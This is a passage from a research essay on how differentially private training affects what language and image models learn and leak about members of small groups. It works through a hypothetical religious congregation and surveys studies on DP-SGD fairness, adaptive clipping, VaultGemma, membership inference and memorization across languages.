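| CheXpert | 224,000 | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |

Berrada and colleagues then compared subgroups of patients defined by combinations of age, sex and race. Across 20 training runs at ε = 8, the gaps between a subgroup's AUC and the overall AUC were about the same with and without privacy. Results varied more for smaller subgroups, but the average difference stayed close to zero whatever the subgroup's size. The finding also held at stricter privacy budgets. They suggest that the gaps in earlier work came from inaccurate private models and are not intrinsic to DP.

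This result is compatible with the theorems. At ε = 8, exp(ε) is about 3,000, so Feldman's ceiling rules out almost nothing, and Sanyal and colleagues' first theorem applies only when ε is below 1.11. The groups here also differ from the congregation, whose answer is unlike everybody else's. A sign of pneumonia on an X-ray means much the same for patients of different ages and races, so a network can learn most of what it needs about a small group from the other patients. Berrada and colleagues caution that a group may need some minimum size before a private model performs as well for it as an ordinary one does, and that this size could depend on how much the group's members resemble other people.

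The disagreement with the July 2026 audit is harder to settle because both studies used ε = 8. They may disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose private training lowers a model's scores for every patient by the same amount. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same, but if no score now reaches the threshold for a positive answer, accuracy on the positive cases drops to zero. A model could pass Berrada and colleagues' test and fail Suleymanov and colleagues'. Their training methods also differed a great deal. Suleymanov and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on at most about 30,000 records, in batches of 64, with the same settings they had used without privacy. Berrada and colleagues had far more data and a pre-trained network, and they list much larger batches and careful tuning of the noise among the main reasons for their accuracy.

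Studies disagree more directly about networks trained without any public data. Berrada and colleagues report that their finding also holds for models trained from scratch on smaller datasets from earlier studies. Demelius and colleagues trained small networks from scratch at ε = 5 and found that DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of six datasets. The two results conflict as general claims about training from scratch, though differences in data, groups and measures may explain why.

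### Is the public data really public?

The X-ray results depend on a distinction between private data, which DP protects, and public data, which it does not. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to this distinction in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), mainly because information that anyone can access on the web can still be private. People post things for a particular audience, or without thinking that a company might train a model on them, and other people post things about them without asking. If a developer pre-trains a model on such data, it is misleading to call the model private just because its fine-tuning used DP.

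Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. They don't consider this a major limitation because non-sensitive public datasets are widely available, though they advise developers to choose them carefully. That is reasonable for a hospital that pretrains its model on photographs of everyday objects, but less convincing for their most accurate results on ordinary photographs, which relied on a proprietary collection of 4 billion images from public web pages.

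The objection is decisive for the congregation. The hernia post is on a public forum, so a developer would probably use it in pre-training, where no privacy guarantee applies. The model could then memorize both the rule about the elders and the details of the brother's operation. Later fine-tuning with DP on other people's data would not necessarily remove the rule, and its guarantee would not cover the details of the operation. Public pre-training can keep DP from weakening a rare view, but when that view exists only in the public data, it does so by leaving the person who wrote about it unprotected.

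Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also warn that common benchmarks may overstate how well this approach works, because their stand-ins for private records often closely resemble the public data. The X-ray result partly answers this criticism, since X-rays look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet-21K. But Xu and Chen found in a theoretical analysis that private fine-tuning works less well the more the features of the two datasets differ, and that pre-training doesn't guarantee an improvement. This is consistent with Berrada and colleagues' result, because one successful transfer from photographs to X-rays doesn't show that every transfer will succeed. In the congregation's case, a developer would need to know whether pre-training on other people's writing gives the model features that make the rule easy to learn from a few private examples, and neither paper addresses this.

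### Better settings and better clipping

Some of the harm in early experiments may have come from poor settings. Researchers often ran DP-SGD with the learning rate, batch size and other settings that had worked best without privacy. De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that DP-SGD need not make a model less fair if the developer tunes these settings for the private model. Demelius and colleagues tested this claim on four sets of records about people, on CelebA and on a set of handwritten digits. They tried up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset and kept the one with the best overall performance.

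Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets. It reduced the accuracy gap between groups on three of them, but eliminated the harm DP had done only on COMPAS. On CelebA and the digits, where DP had widened the gap, tuning didn't significantly narrow it. The evidence conflicts on whether tuning is a dependable remedy, and the newer evidence suggests it isn't. Tuning is still worth doing, because it made accuracy and fairness more predictable than reusing the old settings did. But each additional training run on the private data can leak a little more about it, and a developer has to count that against the privacy budget.

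Demelius and colleagues also show that whether DP appears to harm a group can depend on the measure used. On Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes, DP widened the gap in accuracy between men and women but not the gap in AUC. On an employment dataset, it widened the gap in AUC between people with and without vision difficulties but not the gap in accuracy.

Another remedy is to change how DP-SGD clips. A fixed cap is hard to choose in advance, so some developers use adaptive clipping, which adjusts the cap during training so that a set share of gradients exceeds it. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, showed that this can work very badly for minorities. As the model learns the majority's patterns, their gradients shrink, and so does the cap. Eventually the cap is so small that an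 example the model gets badly wrong has no more influence than one it gets slightly wrong.

One demonstration of the problem uses a very simple task with no privacy noise. A learner estimates the average of a set of numbers, 60 percent of them close to 0 and 40 percent close to 1, so the right answer is about 0.4. Without clipping, the numbers near 1 pull harder when the estimate is too low, and the estimate settles at 0.4. When clipping puts a tiny cap on each number's pull, every number pulls equally hard, so the larger group outweighs the smaller one and the estimate ends up at 0.

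Zhao and colleagues address this by setting a minimum for the cap. They tested it on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and on a version of the handwritten digits with only about 600 training images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Accuracy on the worst class was more than 10 percentage points higher than with unbounded adaptive clipping, and 5 points higher than with a fixed cap. Fashion MNIST has equal numbers of every kind of garment, and its difficult classes are shirts, coats and pullovers, which look alike. The minimum therefore helps with examples that are hard to learn, whether or not they are rare.

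These gains are possible because DP-SGD, as developers commonly use it, loses more accuracy than the privacy guarantee requires. Better settings and better clipping can recover the difference, which may be large for a class with 600 examples. They can't raise the limit on accuracy for a singleton, because that limit follows from the guarantee and applies to every training method that provides it. Feldman suggests giving smaller groups a looser privacy budget if the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk. That would raise the limit, but members of those groups would have less privacy protection than everyone else.

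## How many people must share a view before a private model can learn it?

The limit on a singleton loosens as soon as a second person in the data holds the same view. Removing one person's post changes the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε), and removing a second person's post changes it by at most exp(ε) again, so for k people the factor is at most exp(kε). This is the group bound, and Feldman notes that it extends the ceiling on accuracy from one example to several. Suppose k people each contribute one unit of data, and p is again the probability of the most likely answer given everybody else's data. A private model then gives the right answer with a probability of at most

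exp(kε) × p

plus a term that depends on δ and is negligible when δ is tiny and k is small.

### How fast the ceiling rises

The table shows this ceiling for ε = 0.5 and ten equally likely answers, so that p is 0.1.

| People in the data who hold the view | Ceiling from the group bound | Sharper ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 73.9% | 66.5% |
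| 5 | no limit | 79.7% |
| 6 | no limit | 87.7% |

The last column applies a bound from *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) once for each person. The bound works because DP also limits how quickly the chance of a wrong answer can fall as people are added. With three holders, the model is wrong at least 55.2 percent of the time. A fourth holder can divide that by at most exp(0.5), or about 1.65, so the model is still wrong at least 33.5 percent of the time. The simple formula gives no limit at five people, but the actual ceiling on correct answers only approaches 100 percent.

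The starting point is lower for the congregation, because models that have read nothing by its members correctly answer "no" to the question about the signature only 5 percent of the time. At ε = 0.5, at least five members must each contribute a post before a private model can answer correctly more than half the time, and at least eight before it can reach the 90 percent that an ordinary model reached from the hernia post alone.

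Removing the simple limit takes about ln(1/p)/ε people. With ten possible answers, tightening ε from 0.5 to 0.1 raises that number from 5 to 24. With ε held at 0.5, increasing the possible answers from ten to a thousand raises it only from 5 to 14.

All these numbers are upper limits set by the privacy guarantee, and a trained model may fall far short of them. Some private methods do reach the limits. For example, a developer could count the posts that report the rule, add random noise to the count, and answer "no" if the result is high enough. Che and colleagues prove that no method with the same ε can make a bigger difference between datasets with and without a given number of copies. At ε = 0.5 and four copies, that difference is 63 percentage points. But this method requires the developer to know about the rule already. A language model has to learn millions of such things at once without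 anyone listing them.

### Invented facts in GPT-2

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how often a fact must appear before a model trained with DP-SGD learns it. They invented 30 facts, such as the capital of an imaginary country called Zephyria, so that no model could already know them. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these facts for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch, with five facts at each frequency. They counted a frequency as high enough if the model gave the correct answers for its five facts an average probability of at least 0.5.

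Without differential privacy (DP), the pre-trained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times, and at ε = 13 and ε = 6 it learned none. Even at ε = 1,311, which is much too loose to protect anyone, it needed more repetitions than it did without DP. The paper gives both 7 and 30 as the number needed at that setting. A GPT-2 that started from random weights needed 30 at the same ε, so 7 fits better with the paper's finding that the pre-trained model learns at lower frequencies. At stricter budgets, the model with random weights learned nothing.

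Nearly all of the lost accuracy in these failures came from the training method, not the privacy guarantee. If an answer is one of thirty equally likely names, the sharper ceiling at ε = 6.4, the strictest budget in the experiment, allows a model to be right up to 99.8 percent of the time after training on a single sentence. GPT-2 still failed with 60 sentences per epoch.

The experiment exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because DP-SGD works much better with large datasets and large batches. The training set had only 580 sentences, so a fact repeated 60 times made up a tenth of the data, and the batches contained about 64 sentences. The thresholds of 30 and 60 are therefore poor estimates of how many people a modern model would need. The experiment also made learning easier by using the same template for every repetition of a fact. Sixty members of a congregation would each explain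 their rule differently, so their gradients would be less similar.

### False answers instead of silence

Ramesh and colleagues found that when privately trained models have not learned a fact, they tend to make something up rather than say they don't know. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science that were created after GPT-J's pre-training. The model then wrote an article for each of those titles, and another language model split the result into separate claims and checked each one against the real article.

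| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, fine-tuning at ε = 8 left the model no more accurate than before. On the science articles, which mostly cover subjects already in GPT-J's earlier training data, the private models kept a small part of the gain. The differences are modest, and the one between ε = 16 and no DP on the AI articles was not statistically significant. But human raters saw the same pattern. Among AI articles that had scored at least 50 percent, the source supported 54 percent of the claims made by the model trained without DP and 32 percent of those made by the model at ε = 16.

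For example, both private models described AlphaEvolve, an AI system for discovering algorithms, as a shooter video game. The ordinary model was also wrong, describing it as a system that generates the structures of molecules. DP therefore adds to a problem that language models already have. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise flattens the model's predictions, moving probability from the right next word to many alternatives, while the model still has to pick one. They did not test whether further training could get a private model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

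For a small group, a made-up answer can be worse than no answer. If a chatbot replies that it has no information about the congregation, a nurse can ask the patient, but a nurse who reads a fluent account of the wrong rule has no reason to ask.

### VaultGemma

The best evidence on large-scale private training comes from VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Google used DP-SGD from the first step of pre-training, so the privacy guarantee covers all the pre-training data. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's privacy budget as ε ≤ 2, with δ at most about one in nine billion. It was the largest open model of its kind at the time, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still used it as the example of DP at production scale.

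Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million passages from the training data. It never reproduced the next 50, even allowing for small differences. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy sometimes did.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that this test had missed the passages a model is most likely to memorize. They used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model about twice its size. One of the passages VaultGemma completed was a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that a model could hardly guess. Diwan and colleagues could not check how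 often these passages occur in VaultGemma's own training data. Their result is still consistent with the guarantee, which limits the effect of any one sequence of text but allows a passage that appears in many sequences to have a much larger effect.

On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and 6.0 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The two Gemma models were much closer on a multiple-choice test of social common sense, where VaultGemma scored 46.2 percent and Gemma 3 scored 49.3 percent. We would expect this pattern if DP mainly affects things that few documents mention, although random guessing would score about 33 percent on the second test. Gemma 3 is also newer and was trained on different data, so privacy doesn't account for all of the gap on TriviaQA.

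Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which has the same mix of training data but more parameters. On the science articles, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, and 50.3 percent of Gemma 2's were. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although its training ended before any of those articles existed. Private training on the articles therefore seems to have helped VaultGemma very little on these topics.

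### One prolific writer or fifty occasional ones

What VaultGemma can learn depends on its privacy unit, a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also included some documents up to seven times, and each copy is a separate unit under the guarantee. For a post included seven times, the group bound therefore weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 14, which allows a probability ratio of about 1.2 million.

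Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, a blog post about the model's release, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but generally does if many sequences contain relevant information. The formal guarantee alone doesn't justify the first claim. At ε = 2, with ten equally likely answers, the guarantee allows the probability of the correct answer to rise as high as 74 percent after one sequence.

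VaultGemma's training details give a better reason. By the rough calculation used earlier for DP-SGD, one example's total push on the model, divided by the accumulated noise, is at most B√T/(σN). VaultGemma trained for T = 100,000 steps on batches of about B = 518,000 sequences, with σ = 0.61, and its thirteen trillion training tokens make about N = 12.7 billion sequences. The ratio is about 0.02, so roughly fifty sequences would have to push in exactly the same direction to equal the typical noise in that direction. The real number is probably higher, because the pushes from different texts never align perfectly. A short post also shares its sequence's limited influence with the other text Google packed into that sequence.

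Suppose fifty members of the congregation each write one post about the elders. Their combined effect on training barely matches the noise, so VaultGemma may not learn the rule. Suppose also that one man has a theory of medical consent that only he accepts, and his blog fills 500 sequences with it. His blog can affect training up to ten times as much as the fifty posts combined. A per-sequence guarantee can therefore let a model learn one person's eccentric view and miss a view that fifty people share.

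The blogger also gets much less protection than someone who writes a single post. Under the group bound, δ grows even faster than ε. For someone with twelve sequences, VaultGemma's guarantee weakens to ε = 24 with a δ of about 0.46. From thirteen sequences on, δ exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Tighter calculations designed for DP-SGD give better results, but the blogger is still less protected than the person with one post.

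### Protection for each person

The alternative is to make the person the unit, so that the blogger's 500 sequences count once and the fifty members count fifty times. The ceiling in the first table is a number of people only under this choice. Sinha and McKenna say it would be the better choice where the data map clearly to users.

The choice makes a large difference in real data. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used about 240,000 emails by employees of the energy company Enron. The median sender wrote two of them and the most prolific wrote 5,049. If a developer protects each email at ε = 1, the group bound gives the median sender ε = 2 and the most prolific sender ε = 5,049.

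Two methods can give everyone equal protection. The first keeps at most k texts per person and adds enough noise to hide all k. The second, user-wise DP-SGD, draws a batch of people at each step, averages the gradients of several texts by each person, and clips that average before adding noise. User-wise DP-SGD was slightly better in most comparisons. It can also draw different texts by the same person at different steps, so it doesn't have to discard most of a prolific person's writing.

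Both methods made a small GPT-2 much worse at predicting the emails. Chua and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. With user-wise DP-SGD, perplexity was about 33 at ε = 1 and 28 at ε = 8, compared with about 19 without privacy. These figures don't show whether the model learned any rare views, and perplexity may be misleading about that. In the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, private models often had lower perplexity than ordinary ones on the science articles but got more facts wrong.

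User-wise training can dilute what the model learns from the congregation. If only one of the member's twelve posts explains the rule, training averages its gradient with those of the other eleven before clipping. If all twelve posts were about the rule, her average gradient would push the model more consistently towards it, but clipping would still hold her influence to the same maximum as everyone else's.

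Protection per person is also harder to achieve, mainly because there are fewer people than texts. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* explains that it takes significantly more noise than protection per example, and that the problem gets worse as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), the research that guided VaultGemma's design, notes that its results can be read as describing protection per person, with the number of users in place of the number of examples. On that reading, VaultGemma's 12.7 billion units would have to be 12.7 billion people, more than are alive. If 100 million people had written the data, each person's influence could be about 127 times as large relative to the same noise. To compensate, Google would have had to increase the noise relative to the batch size by the same factor. It would also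 have needed to know who wrote each document, which is often impossible for text from the web.

Many developers therefore still protect single texts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, observes that most papers on synthetic text don't mention their privacy unit, which suggests that they protect individual examples. The guide also reports that protection per person is widely used in industry. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) found that URANIA, a system for summarizing chatbot conversations, guarantees privacy only for single conversations, so it sets no fixed limit on what the summaries can reveal about someone who has had hundreds. The paper's own method adds up everything a person contributed and clips the total to the same limit for everyone.

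Even a per-person guarantee may not protect information that many people share. *How to DP-fy Your Data* gives the example of many people pasting the same secret document into a chatbot. The guarantee holds for each person, but the secret may still leak because no single person's data is needed to reveal it. If fifty members of the congregation wrote about the rule and all of them also mentioned that one of the elders had cancer, DP would let a model learn both, even if the elder had written nothing.

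## Are members of small groups easier to expose?

In theory, an accurate model has to store details about a person when nobody else in its training data shares that person's view. Storing those details does harm only if somebody can extract them or tell that the model learned from that person. Experiments mostly find that unusual data are easier to detect. But they tested unusual data such as phone numbers and X-rays rather than opinions, and group size explains only part of the difference in how easily data are detected.

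### Rare phone numbers

*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li et al., 2024) studies attempts to remove someone's data from a trained language model. Retraining without the data is too expensive for large models, so developers adjust the existing model instead. Researchers usually test such a method by removing randomly chosen texts and checking whether membership inference can still distinguish them from texts the model never saw. A random choice seldom includes an unusual text, so a method can pass this test and still fail to protect the people with the most unusual data.

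The main experiment used emails from the Enron collection that contain phone numbers. Houston's area code, 713, appears there 135,307 times, while 484, the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and Llama-2 7B on 50,000. They then removed a random 1 percent of the training emails. In a second run, they changed the area code in those emails to 484 before training, so any difference in exposure had to come from the code. In a third, they removed unaltered emails with the rarest codes.

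They scored exposure by how much better an attack does on the model than on one retrained without the emails:

exposure = (AUC on the model − AUC on the retrained model) / AUC on the retrained model

AUC here is the probability that the attack ranks a removed email above an unseen one. If the attack does no better than chance on the retrained model, an exposure of 0.19 means an AUC of about 0.60, and 0.34 means 0.67. The table shows some results for an attack based on the model's loss.

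| Model and removal method | Random emails | Same emails with a rare code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no removal | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| GPT-2, retraining the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| GPT-2, noisy training and removal | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
| Llama-2, no removal | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Llama-2, noisy training and removal | 0.033 | 0.180 | 0.104 |
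| Llama-2, gradient ascent | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |

Wei and colleagues compared how exposed rare and random emails were to three attacks, with each of seven removal methods and with no removal. Testing two models and two kinds of rare email gave 96 comparisons. Rare emails were at least 20 percent more exposed in 80 comparisons and less exposed in 12. Those 12 all used Llama-2, and most involved methods such as gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the removed emails badly. The model can end up predicting them worse than a model that never saw them, which an attacker can also detect.

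The gap exists before any removal, so it comes from training. Percentages can exaggerate it. For example, retraining GPT-2's last layers left rare emails more than four times as exposed as random ones, but much less exposed than before. The noisy method, which uses DP-SGD, best balanced privacy and model quality. It roughly halved exposure for both groups, so most of the relative gap remained.

"Minority" in the paper's title means any underrepresented value in the data. Besides area codes, the researchers tested rare email domains and rare years of court judgments, but no social groups. The altered emails also differ from the hernia post because, in the GPT-2 experiment, a hundred of them shared the code 484. They are more like a hundred members of the congregation who all mention the elders than like one woman who does.

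### Small groups and unusual people

Suleymanov and colleagues also found that smaller subgroups were more exposed to membership inference, and they offer an explanation. Let Δ be the change in a model's raw score on an example when that example joins the training data. A larger Δ makes membership easier to detect. Under simplifying assumptions,

Δ ≈ (1/n) × (∇s)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here n is the number of training examples from the person's group, and ∇ℓ is the example's gradient. ∇s measures how the score responds to changes in the model's parameters, and H measures how strongly the group's data constrain those parameters. All else equal, an example from a group with ten examples changes the score a hundred times as much as one from a group with a thousand.

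The approximation requires that the group's data largely determine how the model treats the group. The congregation meets this condition, because the model can learn the rule about the elders only from the congregation's data. The 300 people who combine six common opinions do not, because millions of other people's data constrain the same parameters. Members of a tiny group are therefore not necessarily easy to detect.

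The formula also includes the gradient, so exposure can differ between groups of the same size. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*. They used 1,000 handwritten images of each digit and treated each digit as a group. They measured exposure by an attack's advantage, which is zero for guessing and 100 points for perfect detection. In a network with one hidden layer, the most exposed digit was 14.2 points above the least exposed. Differential privacy cut this gap to 7.5 points at ε = 10 and 2.7 at ε = 1. The digits that contributed most to the network's gradients were the most exposed.

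DP sets the same upper limit on everyone's exposure, but an ordinary example may be far below that limit and an unusual one close to it. A stricter limit leaves less room for such differences. The gaps between social groups were much smaller than those between digits. In law school records, where one racial group outnumbered the other by more than five to one, the gap was 0.9 points without DP and 0.4 at ε = 1.

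Studies disagree about whether DP helps here partly because they measure exposure differently. Older audits used one detection threshold for a whole dataset or group, and by those measures DP slightly widened the gap in exposure between digits in a convolutional network. When Yang and colleagues gave each image its own threshold, the gap without DP was larger, at 4.9 points, and DP narrowed it to 3.5. Clipping the gradients of high-contributing groups more tightly narrowed it further, to 2.9, but lowered accuracy by about two points. In the congregation's case, tighter clipping would protect the woman who posted by making her community's rule even harder to learn.

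Evidence from hospitals also shows that being unusual differs from belonging to a small group. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether patients are easier to detect when a model's representation of their chest X-ray strongly encodes their age, sex or race. The researchers trained sets of 200 small networks on features from existing image models, giving each network a random half of the patients. On one of their two datasets, all 72 associations between encoding and exposure were statistically equivalent to zero. Erasing most of the demographic information left exposure unchanged.

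Patients with atypical X-rays were more exposed, and larger networks and longer training increased exposure for patients in general. With one set of features, the attack's AUC was 0.69 against a simple linear model and 0.91 against a network with a hidden layer. The share of patients with an individual AUC of at least 0.9 rose from 1.4 to 59.6 percent. The larger network was no better at diagnosis, so the extra exposure was not needed for accuracy. This seriously limits any argument from the theorems to real leaks, because even if a model has to memorize something about rare people, it can expose them far more than its task requires.

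### Leakage across languages

Languages offer another test of whether rarity causes exposure, because some have far less training text than others. In *Memorization is Language-Sensitive*, Satvaty, Visman and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia family of language models on the same texts in several languages. Texts in languages with less training data were consistently more vulnerable to an attack based on how well the model predicts a text. Word-for-word recall, however, depended more on whether the model had seen the text in pre-training or in fine-tuning.

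*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, among similar languages, models tend to memorize more from those with less data. This suggests that comparing unrelated languages can hide the effect of rarity. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reviews a different explanation, that redundancy in a text predicts memorization better than frequency alone. If so, a model may recite a post full of stock phrases more easily than an unusual one, even if the unusual one is easier to detect.

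In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) found large differences in how much training text models reproduced across four languages that all have plenty of text. They fine-tuned small language models on medical sentences in English, French, Spanish and Italian, then gave the models the first five words of training texts. The English model reproduced fewer than 1,000 distinct pieces of training text and the French one about 1,200, compared with more than 6,000 for Spanish and 8,000 for Italian. To explain the differences, Mishra and colleagues point to longer words and to redundancy, meaning how well neighboring words predict each other.

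The redundancy explanation fits Italian, which had the highest redundancy score (8.7), but Spanish leaked at least six times as much as English despite a lower score (7.4 against 7.8). Each language also had its own pre-trained model, which could account for some of the differences. The ranking of languages changed with the attack. Membership inference was most accurate in English, at 59 percent, and no better than chance in French. Exposure to one attack is therefore an unreliable guide to exposure to another, and none of these studies supports a simple rule that the rarest text leaks most.

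### What a developer's test can find

Membership inference often fails on large language models, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues note in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025). Even when it works, detecting membership is not always a privacy risk by itself, according to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025). The risk is greater when the attacker needs only a few facts about the person, or when, as *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) points out, everyone in the dataset has the same illness. Reports on new language models tend to measure extraction instead of membership inference.

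Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is typical. Google tested the models much as it later tested VaultGemma, using 100-token passages from across the training data. It counted both exact matches and near copies, defined as those within an edit distance of 10 percent. Gemma 3 models reproduced long passages at a much lower rate than earlier Gemma and Gemini models, and near copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones. Google then ran the matching outputs through software that flags possible personal information. The software flagged nothing, although its rules are broad enough to cause many false alarms.

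This is good evidence that Gemma 3 rarely recites personal information from a typical passage, but much weaker evidence about any one unusual post. Even if Google had tested a million passages and found no leaks, the true rate could still be three in a million. The largest Gemma 3 model trained on 14 trillion tokens, which would make 140 billion passages of this length if all the tokens were text. At that rate, about 420,000 passages could leak, and the people who wrote them may not be a random sample of writers.

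Results also depend on the choice of prompts and passages. VaultGemma passed its test, but Diwan and colleagues still got it to complete passages that recur in public training text. The Gemma 3 test would also miss a paraphrase. If a model retold the hernia operation story in new words, with the right hospital and month, the output would not count as memorized, so the software would never check it. Even an exact copy might pass the check if the post didn't name the brother, though his neighbors would recognize him.

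### Removing the most exposed people

A developer who deletes the most exposed training examples may expose others that had been safe. Carlini and colleagues found this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labeled photographs. Their attack could identify 1.5 percent of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.01 percent of other images. A small number of images accounted for most of that success, so without the 5,000 most exposed, the attack should have identified only 0.1 percent of the rest. But when the researchers deleted those 5,000 and retrained the network, the attack identified 0.6 percent of the remaining images.

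The newly exposed images had been hard to detect because a few others resembled them, and they became unusual once those others were deleted. For ten of the newly exposed images, deleting just the 25 most relevant training images produced more than half of the increase in exposure that deleting all 5,000 had produced. The smaller dataset was not the cause, since deleting 5,000 random images had almost no effect. The remaining images were also still exposed when Carlini and colleagues replaced the deleted ones with 5,000 mislabeled images from another dataset, so the effect did not come from freeing up the network's limited capacity to memorize.

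The same could happen on the forum. Suppose the model has also learned from the second member's post about the tonsil operation, and the first member then asks the developer to remove her posts. His post becomes the model's only source on the rule. By Suleymanov and colleagues' approximation, halving the number of examples doubles the signal that exposes him. A privacy test run before she withdrew would no longer be a reliable measure of his risk.

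Borkar and colleagues later found the same effect in language models. They inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on that text. They extracted as many addresses as they could with 25,000 prompts, but when they deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original model again, it leaked new ones. After four rounds, the same prompts extracted no more addresses, though different prompts might have. Random variation between training runs did not explain the new leaks. The original model had already predicted the newly leaked addresses unusually well, which suggests that they had been close to leaking from the start.

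Adding some people's data could also expose others. Under one sampling method, a model fine-tuned on half of the addresses leaked 57, while a model fine-tuned on all of them leaked 283. The additional leaks included addresses that were already in the smaller dataset. In a related experiment, some addresses leaked only after further training on text with similar names. When the researchers removed the overlapping text, 167 of 177 such leaks disappeared.

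So having more contributors may not mean less exposure for each. Posts by more members can reduce what a model needs to store, but only because the members share a rule. Email addresses share no such rule, so adding more of them only gave the model more training on similar names. Adding forum posts could have both effects, since a second post that mentions the same elders or hospital could also make details of the first easier to extract.

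### Exposure without memorization

A model can reveal something about a person whose writing it was never trained on, for example by inferring a trait from how the person writes. *DAIQ* (2025) tests whether language models infer demographic traits from the wording of a question that doesn't mention any, and whether they then treat the person differently. It cites earlier findings that small demographic hints in a prompt can change a model's answers, and that GPT-4's descriptions of people with marginalized identities were more stereotyped and less individual.

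Rare traits are hard to infer from a single clue because so few people have them. Suppose 90 percent of the congregation's 300 members would use a certain phrase when asking about an operation, and only one in a million other people would. In a country of 300 million, 270 members and about 300 outsiders would use the phrase, so someone who uses it has a 47 percent chance of being a member. If all the members live in one town of 3,000 people and the writer mentions living there, membership is almost certain. The chatbot can infer this from how the community speaks and where it lives, without any information from the writer's past. The same information about the community would help it serve her well.

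Someone who knows that a person belongs to the community can apply whatever the model has learned about the community to that person. This is how the hospital manager could harm a member who had never posted. Membership inference would reveal nothing about her, and she has no data to withdraw.

Group-level harm can affect large groups too, but members of a small group are easier to identify. Knowing that a writer is one of 300 members leaves 299 other candidates, and also knowing the writer's birthday leaves, on average, fewer than one other. A true statement about people with a particular role can be even more revealing. If the community has five elders, a report that one of them has cancer narrows it to five people, while the same report about the clergy of a large church would identify nobody.

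If the hernia post was the model's only source about the rule, deleting it would protect the member who never posted, but it would also leave the model unable to represent her. Once several members have written about the rule, no single member can protect her by withdrawing, and none can consent on behalf of the other 299.

A less accurate model would not reliably protect members of small groups either. Chen and colleagues found that language models exaggerate how well identity predicts opinion, so a model that has learned the rule may assume every member follows it. If a surgeon relies on the model's account, any members who are content to sign a form alone may face a delay because of a rule they don't follow.

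## What does aligning a model with many values require it to store?

How much a model has to store about individuals depends on whether its developer wants it to mention a view, answer from that view, or express it in proportion to how many people hold it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works on these aims and argue that each aim also needs its own kind of evidence about people.

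### Listing a view

An Overton-pluralistic answer only has to include the view and describe it roughly. A few public texts can supply that, and none has to come from a member. Wu and Bodhwani score such answers with two fractions:

coverage = (views the model lists that people hold) / (all views that people hold)

validity = (views the model lists that people hold) / (all views the model lists)

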